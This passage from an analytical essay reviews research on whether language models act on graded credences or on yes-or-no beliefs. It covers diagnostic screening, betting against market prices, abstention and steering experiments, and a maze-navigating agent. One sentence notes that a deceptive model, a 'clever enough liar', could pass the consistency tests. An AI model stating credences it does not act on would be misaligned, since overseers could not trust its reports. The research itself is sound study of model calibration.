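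The most useful result for researchers who want a practical read-out is that, in the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90 per cent of what all the other answers together could predict. The percentage refers to the part of the concordance index above 0.5. To use invented figures, if all the answers gave an index of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. In weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary.

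### Model or conversation

The same weights can produce different reasoning about the same patient, so it is unclear whether a credence belongs to the model or to one run of it. According to Wilder, it could belong to the model itself, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with an entire conversation. The choice determines whether a model that gives conflicting answers in two roles counts as one incoherent agent or as two simulated agents that disagree.

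Smolin and Wilder measured this. They chose 30 cases in each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. The model then continued each piece of reasoning five times, giving a probability each time, for a total of 750 answers per model and area. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to one case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. For example, a model might give 8 to 12 per cent every time it continued one piece of reasoning about the patient, and 20 to 25 per cent every time it continued another.

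In a second experiment, they wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and used all 16 prompts after each. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted other answers given after the same piece better than they predicted answers given after a different piece about the same case. But they often predicted those answers too. The weights therefore seem to give all runs of a model a similar tendency, and the reasoning in each run moves the model's degree of belief up or down.

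Averaging answers from many conversations estimates the tendency that the runs share, but the model might not have that average credence in any single run. The problem is easier to see with a belief set. If the model's degree of belief is close to the threshold, it may believe that the patient is ill in one run and suspend judgement in another.

### What a choice adds to the stated probability

A model's stated probability predicts its choices well, but the choices may also draw on information that the probability leaves out. Khurram Yamin and colleagues devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.20 probability of having heart disease. In a separate session, it diagnoses 30 of them with the disease. If the model's choices depend only on its credence and chance, those 30 should be ill about as often as the other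 70. If they are ill more often, the model chose using information that its stated probability does not contain.

The condition is that the action *a* and the true state *θ* are independent given the stated probability *p*. It requires no assumptions about how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis or a false alarm, as long as the model's preferences depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, two with real patient data and two with artificial patients from an expert's statistical model. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

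All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues used it to predict whether patients were ill, then added the model's choice as a second predictor. This reduced the average squared error by 15.2 per cent for Llama, but by only 6.2 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero.

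A separate outright belief could explain this, but so could rounding. If a model could have the same credence in two diagnoses but believe only one of them, its choices would reveal a difference that isn't in its stated probability. With rounding, a model with credences of 0.17 and 0.23 in two cases may write "0.20" for both and still act on the difference. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help the models pass, which is what we would expect under either explanation, since recalibration gives both cases the same new number.

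Treating the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of *z* allows for rounding. Smolin and Wilder tested whether choices contained information about the truth beyond their estimate of *z*, and found only a little in capable models. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because they estimated *z* from all the answers, including the choice they were testing.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices change in the right direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the result was compatible with no change at some points on the scale. In the remaining one, Llama on children with fever, the choices moved in the wrong direction.

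Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with the stated credences could have acted as the model did. A clever enough liar could also pass both. An agent that picked its actions and its numbers at random would pass the independence test but fail the direction test.

### Bets against the stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found much larger discrepancies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They first measured a model's confidence that an event would happen, using either token probabilities or a stated probability. Then they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximize its utility.

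Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. The models did understand at least a simple form of the task. When the market priced a fair coin's chance of heads at 25 or 75 per cent, all but one consistently bet on the underpriced side.

The market price is itself evidence, which complicates the comparison. A model with a credence of 0.80 that learns the market price is 0.60 may reasonably lower its credence to 0.70. If it is risk-averse, it should then bet less, but it should not reverse the bet, because its credence is still above the price.

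Another possible explanation for the mistakes is that the model acts on an outright belief instead of a credence. Suppose a model's credence is 0.60 and the market's probability is 0.75. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.75 and is worth $0.60 to the model, while a ticket on the opposite outcome costs $0.25 and is worth $0.40. A model that follows its credence should buy the second ticket, even though it thinks the event will probably happen. A model that follows an outright belief that the event will happen would buy the first, which counts as a mistake in the experiment. The fair coin does not test for this, because neither side is more likely. The published rates do not separate these cases from bets that make no sense on either view, so we cannot tell how many of the mistakes come from acting on outright beliefs.

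A model that bet on one side under one utility function nearly always bet on the same side under another, with a correlation of about 0.90. Something consistent therefore guided the bets, but it was not the confidence that the researchers had measured.

In a further experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models trivia questions and a search tool that was supposed to be completely reliable, and told them to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more often when their measured confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and almost absent for some combinations of model and measure. In another experiment, when a user said an answer was wrong, models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, with many exceptions. GPT-4o did clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this experiment, although it had done badly at betting.

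A model whose confidence matches its accuracy does not necessarily act on that confidence. Across the seven models, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with accuracy, though neither figure is precise with so few models. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes a model that may have acted in line with its credences even though they were very inaccurate. In a chess variant where players secretly choose which piece the opponent has to capture to win, a small Gemini model estimated the location of the hidden target before each move. On 62 occasions it captured a piece that it considered more likely than not to be the target, and it was right once. Capturing the piece was sensible given what the model believed.

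*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that the setting can influence a model's actions directly. Its experiments gave models questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, sometimes with a panel of technical data. A panel of invented data made the models commit to an action about as often as a panel of real data did, yet the probabilities they stated hardly changed. If credence alone guided these decisions, the panel should have had little effect on them.

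These results need not conflict with the finding that a single number predicted models' choices in kidney screening. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models, had them reason before every answer and gave them no market price. For most of their results, they also let a model have its own threshold for each decision, whereas Pal and colleagues judged each bet by what the model's measured confidence implied. A model's choices can therefore be predictable from a single number even if they are irrational given its measured confidence.

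### A key, a door and a wall

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that do not fit the idea that reasoning brings a model's actions into line with its beliefs by making the beliefs more precise. The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the complete maze at every step. Across 3,194 steps, they compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the action it chose when made to act immediately.

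They estimated its beliefs with probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these gave a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*. They then worked backwards from the model's actions to estimate how much it valued each state. If *V*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, the *belief–action gap* is

max over *b* of Σ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *b*) − Σ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *a*),

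where *b* ranges over the possible actions. It measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, judged by the model's own estimated beliefs and values. The principle is the one Stalnaker used to define belief and desire, with numbers added.

Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimated beliefs also became more spread out, and their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. In states the probe had not seen in training, its best guess of the position was right 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after.

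The model's position was in the prompt throughout. The activations at the end of the reasoning may contain less information about it just because the model is about to name a move, so the result does not show that the model became less sure of where it was. The fall in the gap is also hard to interpret, because the researchers estimated the values separately before and after reasoning. The estimates predicted 29 per cent of new actions before reasoning, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four moves, and 45 per cent afterwards. Part of the fall may therefore come from better estimates of what the model wanted. Okcu and colleagues warn that probes show what one can decode from a model, which may not be what it believes.

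Other results don't depend on the probes. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and then walked into it. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. In the decisions where they also questioned it about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times. An answer about the current state went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at the same time in only 14 of those cases. In this maze, then, the model mostly changed its preferred move without changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

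The text of the reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched if it had been undecided, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

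### Changing confidence to change a choice

The results on prediction leave open whether confidence causes a model's choices or merely accompanies them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the decision not to answer. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured the token probability of the answer each model chose. They adjusted these probabilities to match how often answers given with that probability are correct. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

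GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or subject matter of the questions did. At 77 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The abstention rate fell gradually around this point, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about 27 per cent of the time at 97 per cent confidence.

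To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took the average activations from 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 on which it was not. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations reduced the abstention rate from 28.2 per cent to 7.0 per cent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5 per cent.

The effect is large, but it may not come from confidence alone. The researchers measured confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12 in the confident group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the other group. The direction therefore also reflects how close Gemma was to abstaining, so moving along it could change how often Gemma abstains without changing how sure it is of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect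 to a shift in confidence, but that shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is almost the outcome they want to explain. A cleaner experiment would take the direction from the original questions, which had no option to abstain, and check whether moving along it still changes how often Gemma abstains.

*Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) addresses the opposite problem of why a model's internal state appears decoupled from its final behavior. If the two are decoupled, a signal that guides the model's decision to abstain need not guide how it answers.

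In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the confidence measured at the start still predicted which questions a model would skip. But the models did not follow the instruction literally. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 per cent, it should have abstained only at thresholds above 80, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46.

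The models' verbal ratings of their own answers also helped to predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for token-based confidence. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers infer that the models' internal state has several dimensions. But as with the four signals Tran compared, both measures could still be distorted readings of a single credence.

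### Would a yes-or-no state fit as well?

None of these studies compared a graded state with a yes-or-no one. Smolin and Wilder tried two more complicated alternatives to their single number: a pair of numbers for each case, and a more flexible curve linking the number to the choices. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better, which suggests that one number is enough. They never tried a state with only two or three possible values, so the result does not rule out that a simpler state would predict the answers equally well.

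Their tasks also favour credences. Nobody can tell from a short profile whether a patient has kidney disease, and 12 of the 13 decisions come with numerical thresholds, odds or costs. In four of them, the prompt includes an instruction to compare a probability with a threshold. A model that reasons before it answers can write out both its estimate and the comparison. The results show that capable models can produce similar estimates in separate sessions and use them when the task requires it. They provide little evidence about a travel assistant that books a flight to Canberra, because that task involves nothing to weigh up.

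The sharp thresholds of the strongest models make the comparison harder still. If a model always screens patients above some degree of belief and never screens those below it, then for that one decision a yes-or-no state predicts its behaviour just as well as a number. The difference appears only across several thresholds. A model that followed its credence exactly would make these choices:

| Credence that the patient is ill | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 33.3% |
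|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.07 | Screen | No | No | No |
| 0.15 | Screen | Screen | No | No |
| 0.25 | Screen | Screen | Screen | No |
| 0.50 | Screen | Screen | Screen | Screen |

A state with two values can produce at most two of these five patterns if the model always responds to each value in the same way. Adding suspension as a third value allows three. If all five are common in a model's answers, a simple belief set cannot explain them all. The accurate predictions across framings suggest that the strongest models make finer distinctions, but the researchers do not report how often each pattern occurs.

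Five grades of belief would be enough to produce even five patterns, without a credence that has a precise value. An ordering of the kind AGM theory uses can supply those grades. For instance, the warden's ranks could determine which patients to screen at each threshold once someone had matched the ranks to the thresholds. Predicting a model's choices at a new threshold would better test whether the numbers matter. The experiments on new framings and new areas do not test this, because they all use the same four thresholds.

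All four thresholds are also below one half. Under the Lockean thesis, a doctor at these thresholds could sensibly order the test without any outright belief about whether the patient is ill. The decisions therefore hardly test the range where outright belief is supposed to make a difference. Thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 per cent would be more revealing. If a model treated everything above 0.90 as settled, its choices would not respond to differences in probability above that level, whereas choices based on a credence would.

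The gradual curve for GPT-4o's abstentions does not rule out a yes-or-no state either. Suppose the model either believes an answer or doesn't, and abstains only if it doesn't. If token probabilities are an imperfect sign of whether it believes the answer, the share of abstentions will still fall smoothly as measured confidence rises, because each confidence level contains a different mix of believed and unbelieved answers.

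Experiments of this kind cannot rule out an outright belief about a chance, because a model that believes the patient's risk is 15 per cent would make the same choices as one with a credence of 0.15. Describing the model as having a belief about a chance is quite natural for patients, whose risk can be estimated from health statistics. It is less natural in a game of Werewolf, where the other player's role is already fixed and a "15 per cent chance" can hardly be anything but a measure of the model's uncertainty.

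Researchers could run the missing comparison without much difficulty by fitting states with two, three and five values to the same 16 answers, then checking how well each predicts new cases compared with the continuous number. They should include settled questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, as well as uncertain ones, and raise the stakes until a small remaining doubt ought to matter. If a model accepts the same bets on Canberra as on a fact it saw only once in training, but states different probabilities for the two, a yes-or-no state would predict its choices better than the probabilities it states.
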